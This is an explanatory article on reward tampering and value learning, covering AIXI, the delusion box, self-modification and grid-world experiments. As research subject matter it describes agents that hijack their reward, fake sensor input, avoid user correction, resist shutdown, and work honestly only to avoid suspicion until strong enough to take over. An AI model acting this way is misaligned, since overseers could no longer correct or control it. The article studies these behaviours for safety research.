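# Value learners and reinforcement learners: when uncertainty about the goal removes the incentive to tamper with reward

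## What are rewards, utility functions and beliefs about them?

Value learning is an approach to designing artificial agents that start out unsure of their goal and infer it from evidence. It responds to a worry about reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns to maximize a numerical signal called reward. People choose the signal to stand for a task they want done. But the signal is also physical, produced by a sensor, a program or a person with a button, and a skilled enough agent might take control of it directly and leave the task undone. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed the value learner, an agent that assigns probabilities to many candidate goals and treats its observations as evidence about which one is correct. Whether this removes the incentive to tamper with the signal depends on some elementary facts about reward, utility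 and probability, most of which long predate the proposal.

### Actions, observations and histories

An agent is usually modelled as acting in a loop. It takes an action, the environment reacts, the agent receives an observation, and the cycle repeats. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and environment as two machines joined by a pair of tapes, each machine reading what the other writes. The agent has no other access to the world. A history is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations, and a policy is a rule that determines the next action from the history so far. Asking a question or running an experiment is also an action, so the policy determines what the agent will try to find out.

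To compare policies, the agent needs the expected value of each one, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. Suppose that in this world a short route delivers a diamond worth 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses it down a hole, for a value of 0. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. A longer, safe route takes more time and is worth 7 for certain. An agent that maximises expected value takes the short route, despite a one in five chance of ending up with nothing.

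### Two ways to say what is good

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives its values through the same channel as all its other input. Hutter splits each input into an ordinary part and a number, the reward, and has the agent maximise the expected sum of rewards over its lifetime. He does this because humans will eventually be part of the agent's environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". This assumes that the humans keep control of the reward.

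A utility function is a rule that assigns a value to each history or to each state of the world. It is part of the agent's design, whereas a reward is sent to the agent on each cycle. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows how to replace the usual sum of rewards with a utility function from a very wide class. The ordinary reinforcement learner is then a special case whose utility function adds up the rewards in the history and ignores the rest.

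Suppose that in one history, an agent pushes three diamonds into the goal area and receives a total reward of 3. In another, it pushes none, but a faulty counter still sends a total reward of 3. A reinforcement learner rates the two histories as equal. A utility function that counts the diamonds in the agent's camera record assigns them utilities of 3 and 0. A utility function defined over states of the world would count the diamonds actually in the goal area, whatever the camera recorded, but the agent would then have to infer the state from its history.

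Some researchers doubt that the difference matters much. Under the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a received scalar signal. Wyeth and Hutter observe that the theorems relating preferences to rewards typically assume that the next step depends only on the current state, an assumption that fails for agents that must reason from whole histories. Even if the hypothesis is right, it concerns what a signal can express and leaves open who controls the signal.

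### Updating a belief about the goal

Now suppose the agent is unsure which utility function is correct, meaning which one matches what the supervisor wants. Its pool, the set of utility functions to which it gives some probability, has two members. One assigns 1 to a delivered load of diamonds and 0 to a load of rocks, and the other does the reverse. The agent's prior, the probabilities it starts with, is 0.7 on diamonds and 0.3 on rocks.

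Before loading anything, the agent can hold up a diamond and see whether the supervisor nods or frowns. A supervisor who wants diamonds nods 90 per cent of the time, while one who wants rocks still nods 40 per cent of the time, out of politeness. Each figure is a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if a given utility function is correct. Together they determine what the agent learns from a nod.

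Suppose the supervisor nods. The agent multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for diamonds and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for rocks. These add up to 0.75, the total probability of a nod, so the new probability of diamonds, called the posterior, is 0.63 / 0.75 = 0.84. A frown would have had probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, and the posterior for diamonds would have been 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28. This method is Bayes' rule, and an agent that always revises its beliefs this way is a Bayesian agent.

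| Supervisor's response | Probability | Posterior for diamonds | Posterior for rocks | Better load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nod | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.16 | Diamonds |
| Frown | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.72 | Rocks |

Before it looks, the agent should expect its posterior to equal its prior on average. Weighting each possible posterior by its probability gives 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70, which is the prior. This holds for any probabilities, because multiplying the probability of a response by the posterior after it gives the joint probability of the response and the hypothesis, and summing those joint probabilities over all the responses gives the prior. If U is the hypothesis that a given utility function is correct and e runs over the possible pieces of evidence, then Σ P(e) P(U | e) = Σ P(U and e) = P(U).

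This is called conservation of expected evidence. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a high probability of weak evidence in one direction has to balance a low probability of strong evidence in the other. In the table, the likely nod raises the probability of diamonds by 0.14, and the unlikely frown lowers it by 0.42.

The result can feel wrong when the evidence so far has favoured one hypothesis. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) works through such a case. An analyst gives equal probability to two hypotheses about a repeated trial. The first is that the chance of success is exactly one half, and the second is that it could be anything from 0 to 1. Five successes in a row raise the probability of the second hypothesis from 0.5 to about 0.84. Although a sixth success is likely, the analyst should expect that probability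 to remain about 0.84 on average after the next trial. A success, with probability about 0.80, would raise it to 0.90, while a failure, with probability about 0.20, would lower it to 0.60.

The averaging in conservation of expected evidence uses the agent's own probabilities, so it keeps the agent's beliefs consistent with each other but doesn't ensure that its likelihoods are right. If the supervisor in fact nods at everything, an onlooker who knows this can predict that the agent's belief in diamonds will rise to 0.84 after one nod, and to 0.92 after a second if the agent treats the two as independent. The agent itself expects no drift at either step.

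### Why a Bayesian agent wants the evidence

Looking is useful even though it does not shift the belief on average, because the agent can act differently on different answers. Without looking, its best plan is to load diamonds, with an expected utility of 0.7. If it looks first, it loads diamonds after a nod and rocks after a frown, and its expected utility is 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.81, which is 0.11 higher.

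Evidence doesn't always raise expected utility. If the supervisor who wants rocks nods 80 per cent of the time, a frown lowers the probability of diamonds only to about 0.54, so the agent loads diamonds whatever it sees and its expected utility stays at 0.7. But evidence never lowers expected utility, and Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives a short proof. An agent that decides before seeing the evidence must pick one act for every possible piece of evidence, so its expected utility is the largest of several sums, one for each act. If it waits, it can pick the best act for each piece of evidence, so its expected utility is the sum of the largest terms. In the original example, the terms for loading diamonds are 0.63 (nod) and 0.07 (frown), and those for loading rocks are 0.12 and 0.18. Deciding first gives 0.70, the larger of the two sums, and waiting gives 0.63 + 0.18 = 0.81. Waiting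 can never do worse, because the agent can still choose the same act whatever the evidence is.

The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s in a manuscript that Skyrms discusses. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) identifies another forerunner in a neglected 1931 paper.

In this theorem, "free" information must meet conditions beyond costing no money and taking no time. Skyrms lists the assumptions, and one is that the experiment must leave the relevant facts as they were. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello violates this assumption when he checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Another assumption is that the agent expects to update correctly and then choose the best act given what it learned. A prisoner who believes that a captor is about to implant a worm that will make him draw the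 opposite conclusion from every experiment has no reason to run one. Information can also spoil the act it was supposed to inform. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography until a plot summary reveals the villain.

In the supervisor example, the first assumption is that holding up the diamond does not change what the supervisor wants. The second is that the agent trusts its own future reading of the nod. Both are easy to accept for one diamond and one nod, but they are strong assumptions for an agent that can persuade people or rewrite its own software.

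In the example, the correct goal is a fact about the supervisor, so Good's theorem applies to it as it would to any other outside fact. The case is harder when an agent reflects on its own values and has no outside fact to consult. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend the theory to this case and prove that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility under fairly general conditions. They also note that the ordinary guarantee about information no longer holds once an agent's acts change the probabilities of the states it is trying to learn about.

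### Tampering and gaming

An agent can collect reward that its designers never meant it to have in two different ways. The first is to game a badly written reward function. Suppose the designers give the diamond-pusher one point each time a diamond crosses the line into the goal area, and it repeatedly pushes the same diamond in and out. The counter works and the program is intact, so the agent gets exactly the rewards the designers specified, but they specified the wrong thing.

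Reward tampering is interference with the process that produces the reward. The agent might edit the program that computes the points or feed it false information, for example by putting a picture of diamonds in front of the camera. Everitt and colleagues treat these as two subproblems, and define tampering with the reward function as influence that breaks the conditions under which the user expected the function to match the intended task. Blocking a user's deliberate update to the reward function therefore counts as tampering, but the update itself does not. The definition also covers some cases that resemble gaming. Certain versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. An agent that used the bug to set its own score would be tampering, even though it only made moves within the game.

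Writing the reward function more carefully helps prevent gaming but does little to prevent tampering, because an agent that can overwrite a careless reward function can also overwrite a perfect one. The debate over value learners is about tampering, also known by its older name, wireheading.

### The ideal reinforcement learner

Theorists often study the problem through AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner. AIXI initially assumes only that some computer program could generate its environment. It considers every such environment and gives more prior probability to those with shorter descriptions. In each cycle it updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards. No computer can run AIXI, and even Hutter's time-limited version needs twice as much computation for every extra bit allowed in the length of the programs it considers.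 Researchers still use AIXI as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence. AIXI is useful for studying tampering because incompetence cannot explain its behaviour. If it does something its makers would hate, the cause is what it maximises or its prior, and more computing power would not help.

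As early as 2003, Hutter warned that sufficiently intelligent agents may raise their rewards by manipulating or threatening their human teachers. Where there are no humans to manipulate, he wrote, AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". He thought AIXI would probably resist doing so, because the hack was unlikely to help its long-term survival.

A value learner works out what to pursue from evidence, such as people's approval and disapproval. It has no reward to tamper with, but it may well be able to influence this evidence. The question is therefore whether an agent can learn what to value from evidence without gaining an incentive to corrupt it.

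## Why would a capable reinforcement learner tamper with its reward?

Dewey's case for value learners starts with a case against reinforcement learners, which rests on a simplified version of the rule that defines AIXI. Let h be the history so far and a an action the agent could take next. Let z be any complete history that begins with h and a and runs to the end of the agent's life. The agent's choice in cycle k is then

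aₖ = arg maxₐ Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) P(z | h, a)

where the sum runs over every possible z. The bracket adds up the rewards in z from the present cycle, k, to the last one, m. Past rewards are missing because no action can change them. P(z | h, a) is the probability the agent gives to z if it takes action a. The whole sum is therefore the expected future reward of that action, and "arg max" picks the action for which it is largest.

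P can be any probability distribution. AIXI uses one in which the weight of a possible environment halves with each extra bit in the program that generates it (Hutter, 2012, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*).

### From the equation to the argument

The equation scores a history only by its rewards. If the diamond-pusher gets a point for each delivery, deliveries affect its calculation only because, under P, points tend to follow them.

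*Learning What to Value* argues that a reinforcement learner's final goal is observed reward, and that human goals matter to it only as a means to that reward. The agent serves people only while doing so is the best available way to get reward. People must therefore close off every way to get reward without doing the task. This becomes harder as the agent becomes more capable, because an agent that is better at finding ways to earn reward is also better at finding the ones people missed. Punishing the agent for tampering gives it a low reward, which changes what it expects to follow from tampering, or from getting caught, but doesn't change its goal.

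*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that a simple learner may just associate high reward with the actions that satisfied people. A smarter one that understands its own construction may notice that in all its past successes, a high number went into a certain place in memory.

An agent can also tamper with its reward by altering the people whose behaviour determines it. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that AI should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and use it as reinforcement. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) concedes that such an agent might alter people so that they express more happiness. An illustration in the book shows an agent that earns reward by helping a person, then operates on the person's brain so that it gets the reward whether it helps or not.

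### Why control of the reward is not the end

Wireheading is named after experiments on rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) recounts that the rats stimulated themselves compulsively and passed up natural rewards like food. This behaviour mainly endangered the rats themselves, and one might likewise expect an agent that has seized its reward to simply enjoy it.

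Dewey expects a reinforcement learner to go on acquiring resources to protect its reward signal, because its equation adds up rewards over all future cycles and the signal has to keep running. Suppose the agent has fixed its reward at the maximum of 1 per cycle, with 1,000 cycles left, and in each cycle there is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone switches it off for good. Its expected total is about 632. Cutting the risk to 0.01 per cent raises the total to about 952, so a defence that does this is worth having if it otherwise reduces the agent's expected total by less than about 320 points. Further defences bring smaller gains, but the agent can still gain something as long as any risk remains.

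*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes what an agent might do to keep control of its reward. Its computer needs electricity and spare parts, so the agent might seek control over much of the economy, and it would want to stop people from turning it off. Until it was strong enough to stop them, it might do its assigned work only to avoid suspicion. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, also conclude that an advanced agent would have reason to take over its reward. According to the University of Oxford's summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, under two assumptions a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

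Whether a reinforcement learner tries to stay switched on depends on where the zero of its reward scale lies. AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die. Death then counts as zero reward from that point on. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no life is worse than death, but if the designers subtract 1 from every reward, no life is better. The subtraction would not change the choices of an agent certain to live out its full span, but for AIXI, a change of scale can turn a suicidal agent into a dogmatically self-preserving one. Dewey's resource-gathering agent is therefore one that expects more reward from staying on than the zero it would get if switched off.

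### The delusion box

Dewey's argument is informal. In 2011, Ring and Orseau developed a related argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* for a family of agents modelled on AIXI. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its own inputs. Ring and Orseau split the world into an inner environment and the box. The box applies a function d to each observation from the inner environment, and the agent receives only the result. Each action consists of a program for d and an ordinary action in the inner environment. At the start, d leaves observations unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that it has a box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to become as confident of this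 as their argument requires.

They then ask which agents would use the box. All four agents they consider choose actions by expected utility, but differ in what gives them utility and how they weigh the future.

| Agent seeks | Source of utility | Uses the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The reward in each observation | Yes | It can set the reward to 1, the maximum |
| A goal | Observations that show the goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes | Faking the observations can be quicker than earning them |
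| Prediction | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | It can feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge | Ruling out possible environments | Not consistently | Faked observations reveal nothing about the inner environment |

They calculate how confident the reward seeker must be that the box exists before it will use it. Let p be its probability that the box exists and q the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than p, since the reward is 1 if the box is real. Leaving it alone is worth less than pq + (1 − p), even if a world with no box gives the maximum reward. The first value is greater than the second when p > 1/(2 − q). An agent that expects 0.5 without the box will therefore use it by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will do so by about 91 per cent. Increasing the reward available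 without the box raises this threshold, but a sufficiently confident agent will still use the box whenever that reward is below the maximum.

The goal seeker may need far less confidence that cheating will work, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If achieving the goal takes ten steps and faking the evidence takes six, the lower bound on that confidence is 2⁶⁻¹⁰, or one in sixteen. The agent cheats even though it receives no reward signal, because its goal is a condition on what it observes.

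Ring and Orseau offer these results as "statements" with supporting arguments, and prove them where they can. The result for the knowledge seeker, for instance, applies to an agent that already knows its true environment. They expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way.

In the second half of the paper the agents become mortal, because the environment can now read and rewrite their code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case where the only possible change turns the reward seeker into a "simpleton" that always sets the box to output zero. The original agent gets the maximum reward exactly when its code is intact, so it has the same utility and optimal behaviour as an agent built only to survive. This is close to Dewey's point about protecting the supply.

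It also bears on Hutter's reply that AIXI would probably leave its reward alone in order to survive. Hutter gave the same answer in 2012, comparing the hack to taking drugs, though he also cited Ring and Orseau. They too compare the box to drug use, but they note that their reward seeker, unlike a human user, can still reason and receive information from the world. It falsifies only its reward and keeps everything else it needs to avoid danger. The goal and prediction seekers are worse off, because they have to overwrite their observations and so lose that information.

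### A demonstration in a small maze

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) implements a set of approximations of AIXI that run in a web browser, along with small grid mazes to test them in. In the standard 10-by-10 maze, one square holds a dispenser that gives 100 points on about three cycles in four, and each move subtracts one point. The agent doesn't know where the dispenser is, so it keeps a probability for each possible location. It plans by simulating several hundred possible futures, each typically six steps long.

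For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a square that lets the agent modify its own sensors. After the agent enters it, every observation carries the largest reward the software can safely represent, about 10¹⁶. At first the agent explores normally, looking for the dispenser. Once the special square comes within its six-step planning horizon, it abandons the search and goes straight there. Every action then yields the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to do anything useful.

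Aslanides designed the demonstration to illustrate the argument, so the result is unsurprising. The agent's behavior afterwards is more informative. It doesn't gather resources or guard its sensors, because nothing in the maze can take its reward away. Dewey's prediction of an agent that is never sated depends on the environment containing threats.

Aslanides also tested three knowledge seekers and found a weakness in the agent Ring and Orseau favoured. Two of them value observations that they consider improbable. When Aslanides put a source of random noise next to the starting square, both stopped exploring and watched the noise indefinitely. The third explored normally because it values changes in its own beliefs, which noise doesn't produce.

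### When tampering pays

How far ahead the agent plans can determine whether it tampers with its reward. Suppose the diamond-pusher earns an average of 0.6 points per cycle from honest work. It could instead spend ten cycles earning no points while it breaks into the program that computes them. With probability 0.9 it succeeds and receives 1 point per cycle from then on. If it fails, its operators shut it down and it gets nothing more. With 20 cycles left, honest work yields an average of 12 points and the break-in yields 0.9 × 10 = 9. With 100 cycles left, honest work yields 60 and the break-in 81. The two options are equal at 30 cycles.

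Only parts of Dewey's argument need a long horizon. An agent that looks one step ahead still treats human goals as a means, and it will still tamper if a single action is enough. Only an agent that gives weight to distant rewards has reason to work patiently on a break-in or on securing an electricity supply. Designers have some choice about that weight because, as Genewein and colleagues note, a task with no fixed end has no uniquely correct way to weigh near rewards against distant ones. But a short-sighted agent is also bad at any legitimate task that takes long planning. Cohen and colleagues include myopia among the recent approaches to preventing tampering, but they have concerns about it.

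The agent must also know, or find out, that tampering would increase its reward. AIXI can work this out in advance because it plans with an explicit model of its environment. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) contrasts such agents with "model-free" ones, which learn from experience how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. A purely model-free agent would have to tamper by chance before it could learn to do it again. Everitt and Hutter think the distinction is blurry, since a model-free agent may build a model implicitly, and they expect agents to come closer to ideal Bayesian reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether discovering these exploits takes advanced causal reasoning. They argue that people can see how the exploits would raise reward, so there is no principled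 reason why a future learning system could not. Whether today's training produces systems that pursue reward in this way is a separate question.

Finally, the agent must have something within reach to tamper with. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) varied this in small puzzles with keys and doors. Agents received reward for solving the puzzle and for relieving three artificial "needs" that grew over time. Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs at once. Although the total reward from the needs was capped at 0.75 per attempt, which limited the gain from cheating, only 2 of 80 training runs succeeded on one puzzle with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

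That is weaker support for Dewey than it looks, because an ideal maximiser of the equation would tamper a little and then solve the puzzle. An attempt that failed to solve the puzzle could earn at most 0.75, while on every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the reset once or twice and also solving the puzzle. The trained agents did neither well, and their choices stayed close to random. So the cap would have kept an ideal agent solving the puzzle, at least while it couldn't tamper with the reward for doing so, but it didn't protect the training of an ordinary agent.

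### Could safeguards hold?

A modest penalty of 0.1 points for each press of the reset was enough for the agent to solve Metoyer's puzzle again in every run. With a penalty of 0.01, it did so in only 3 of 20 runs. In the break-in example, the risk of failure can also remove the incentive to tamper. Over 100 cycles, tampering earns less expected reward than honest work if the agent's chance of success is below two-thirds. Over an unlimited number of cycles, that threshold falls to 0.6, the ratio of honest reward to stolen reward. Operators therefore have nothing to fear from the agent's goal if they can keep its chance of success below 0.6 and really will shut it down after a failure.

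A more ambitious safeguard is to design the agent's setup so that it cannot tamper with its reward by acting on the outside world, and to let it learn this. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) do this in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* for a variant of AIXI that explores with the help of a human mentor. The agent learns to earn at least as much reward as the mentor and relies on the mentor less and less. They prove that, under a formal assumption, it eventually comes to believe, correctly, that intervening in the outside world has no effect on its reward. It then has no incentive to seek power there. The variant is as intractable as AIXI, but it is a counterexample to the idea that every highly capable reward maximiser must try to take over its surroundings.

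Dewey would answer that the chance of success rises with the agent's ability, and the people policing the link don't improve at the same rate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* grants that AI may not yet have the intelligence or the means to overpower humanity, but calls it dangerous to rely on this lasting indefinitely. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* applies the same standard to a remedy, requiring that the agent neither control its reward signal nor be able to gain control of it later. Safeguards of this kind change what the agent can do or expects to happen, but not the equation, so if one fails, the agent has the same reason to tamper as before.

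## Does a fixed utility function remove the incentive?

Dewey's remedy is to change the equation. *Learning What to Value* replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function U that scores the whole history:

aₖ = arg maxₐ Σ U(z) P(z | h, a)

The rest is as before, with z standing for a complete history. Dewey calls an agent that follows this rule an observation-utility maximiser. It has one fixed U, so it has no uncertainty about its goal.

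A reinforcement learner's rewards are part of z, so it can change its score by changing its rewards. A fixed utility function U is not part of z, so nothing that happens in z changes how U scores it. How much this helps depends on the choice of U. If U just adds up the rewards in z, the agent is still a reinforcement learner and has the same incentive to tamper with them.

Even an agent with a better U could tamper by rewriting U or by giving it misleading observations to score. Dewey addresses each possibility with a separate argument.

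### Rewriting the utility function

Suppose U counts delivered diamonds, and the diamond-pusher expects to deliver three. It then finds a command that would replace U with a function that returns 100 for every history. After the change it would have no reason to push anything, so it would deliver no diamonds. Dewey points out that the agent uses its current U to decide whether to run the command. That U assigns 3 to the history in which the agent keeps working and 0 to the one in which it rewrites itself, so the agent doesn't run the command.

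In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard offers a human parallel. He predicts from his model of the world that if he became a meth addict, he would stop valuing his health and the people close to him. He counts that as a bad consequence because he values them now.

Hibbard had already proved a version of the result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases its expected utility. The proof is consistent with Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier work on the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function.

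*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the argument depends on which utility function an agent uses to score the future when it plans, and on whether it realises that a modified version of itself will act differently. The paper compares three kinds of agent, and the last two columns of the table below apply its definitions to the diamond-pusher.

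| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects later actions to follow | Value of keeping U | Value of rewriting U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function it will have then | Either policy | 3 | 100 |
| Ignorant | The function it has now | Its present policy | 3 | 3 |
| Realistic | The function it has now | The policy it will have then | 3 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites itself. The ignorant agent is indifferent, because it expects to go on pushing diamonds whatever it does to its own code, so it might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to avoid modifying itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches. This is stronger than Hibbard's result, which shows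 only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Such a policy also exists for the ignorant agent, but that agent rates other policies as equally good.

The theorem assumes that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, so it does not rely on the agent being too weak to tamper. U also doesn't have to penalize self-modification, which is useful because a blanket penalty would also stop an agent from making its code faster. But the theorem covers only changes to the agent itself. A chess program of this kind would not set its own utility to the maximum, but it might still alter the chessboard software to report a win.

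### Faking the observations

Ring and Orseau's goal seeker, which uses the delusion box despite its fixed goal, is a warning here.

Dewey answers that U scores the agent's actions as well as its observations. If a history shows the agent taping a picture of diamonds over its camera, U can score the diamonds the camera then records as worthless. The agent would foresee this and have no reason to use the picture. This works only if U discounts tampered readings, because a U that counted every diamond on camera would reward the trick. The argument therefore depends on the designers choosing a good utility function, whereas the first argument applies to whatever utility function the agent has.

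In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard gets a fixed utility function by defining utility over the agent's model of the world. The agent finds the most probable program that could have produced its history so far. The program's internal states represent the state of the world. For any possible future history, the agent works out which sequences of internal states are consistent with it and how probable each one is. The utility of the history is the average of the utilities of those sequences, weighted by probability.

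Suppose the agent covers its lens with a picture of three diamonds. Its model gives a probability of 0.98 that the goal area is empty and 0.02 that three diamonds are there by chance. The utility of the history is 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, whatever the camera records.

An agent like this can also have a positive reason to keep its camera clear. Suppose a diamond is equally likely to be behind either of two walls, and the agent has time to search behind only one. With a working camera, it can see which wall to choose and will deliver the diamond, so its expected utility is 1. If it covers the lens, it has to guess, and its expected utility falls to 0.5. Hibbard notes that this reasoning applies only to environments with some randomness. Once an agent has learned a deterministic environment, it can predict where everything is without looking.

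Hibbard demonstrated by examples that such agents avoid deluding themselves. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a short general proof for an agent that takes a single action. They split the state of the world into an inner state w, such as the positions of the diamonds, and a delusion d, which is whatever the agent has done to its sensor. Suppose the utility function u depends on w alone. The expected utility of an action a is then

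Σ P(w, d | a) u(w) = Σ P(w | a) u(w)

where the left-hand sum runs over all pairs of w and d, and the right-hand sum over w. The two are equal because u(w) is the same for every d, so the probabilities of the different delusions simply add up. Two actions with the same effect on the diamonds therefore have the same value, whatever they do to the sensor.

The proof shows that the agent is indifferent to tampering, not that it has a reason to leave the sensor alone. The agent takes only one action, so it has no later decision for which it would need the sensor. The result still holds approximately if tampering can change u slightly. Everitt and Hutter show that if tampering can change u by at most ε, the expected utility of any action is within ε of what it would be without that dependence, so the agent gains at most 2ε by tampering. This bound does not apply to a utility function that values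 the signal itself.

### Four agents in the rocks-and-diamonds world

In reinforcement learning, people often correct the reward function while the agent is running, so it is not fixed in the way U is. Everitt and colleagues use their grid world to ask what happens then. In this version, two numbers determine the reward at each step:

reward = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + R × (rocks in the goal area)

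The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended setting is D = +1 and R = −1. By mistake, the agent starts with the opposite setting and earns points for rocks. D and R each have a square on the grid, and stepping on it switches that number between +1 and −1. A third square represents the user, and stepping on it sets both numbers to their intended values. The user expects the agent not to avoid this square and not to step on the other two.

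The standard reinforcement learner maximises the reward it will actually receive. It sets the numbers for rocks and diamonds both to +1 and collects both. A rock and a diamond in the goal area cancel out under the initial and intended settings, but with both numbers at +1 they give 2 points per step.

The next two agents use what Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation. At each step k, the agent scores all its possible futures with the reward function it has at step k, even if it expects to have a different one later. If someone changes the function, the agent pursues the new one and may undo its own work, pushing out the rocks it has just pushed in. The two agents differ in whether they plan for such changes.

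**The change-considering agent**, also called the realistic agent, plans for the possibility that a later version of itself will act on a different reward function. Its present function rewards rocks, and a correction would make it stop collecting them, so it walks around the user, leaves the two numbers unchanged and gathers rocks.

**The change-ignoring agent** plans as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions. It sees nothing to gain from changing the numbers and nothing to lose from passing the user, so it takes the ordinary route, gets corrected on the way and gathers diamonds. The correction is a kind of luck, because the agent does not seek it and would have had no reason to go to the user if the user had stood in a far corner.

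**The direct learner** tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it cannot observe, and treats the user's update as evidence about that function. If it knows the update is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as it can and then gathers diamonds. It would not update on a source it knew to be unreliable. It is the only one of the four that resembles a value learner.

| Agent | Approach to the user | The two numbers | Gathers |
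|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | No need of correction | Sets both to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Change-considering | Avoids the user | Leaves them alone | Rocks |
| Change-ignoring | Neither seeks nor avoids | Leaves them alone | Diamonds |
| Direct learner | Goes there at once | Has no use for them | Diamonds |

Two of the agents that do not tamper with their reward are certain about their goal. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function has no reason to change that function.

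### The assumptions

To move beyond one grid, Everitt and colleagues draw each decision problem as a diagram in which arrows represent causal influence. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Even then, the agent may have no reason to do so, because the influence along the chain might be zero.

Their conclusions about current-reward-function agents rest on three assumptions.

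- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.
- It is uninformative, meaning that it carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might change it to learn something from the user's reaction.
- It is state-based, meaning that it scores the state of the world and takes no account of its own later settings. A function that paid a bonus whenever R stood at +1 would give the agent a reason to put it there.

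If all three assumptions hold, the only reason a change-considering agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. A change-ignoring agent has no reason to influence it. This second conclusion requires only the first and third assumptions, because the agent plans as though it will never see its later reward functions. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions will not fully hold in many settings, and recommend judging case by case how much that matters.

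Designers may also choose between the two kinds of planning without noticing. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning, a common algorithm that learns the value of acting as well as possible from now on, may naturally ignore changes, while some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of the actions the agent actually takes, may naturally consider them.

### A test on trained agents

These agents are idealised planners, but Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built the same idea into two ordinary deep reinforcement learning algorithms. Such algorithms store their experiences and train on samples of them. When a new experience brings a reward that differs from the agent's prediction, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both copies with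 the agent's current estimates of reward and long-term value, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower.

In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the recorded reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The ordinary learner exploited the switch, while the modified one did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The same pattern appeared in three other grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each.

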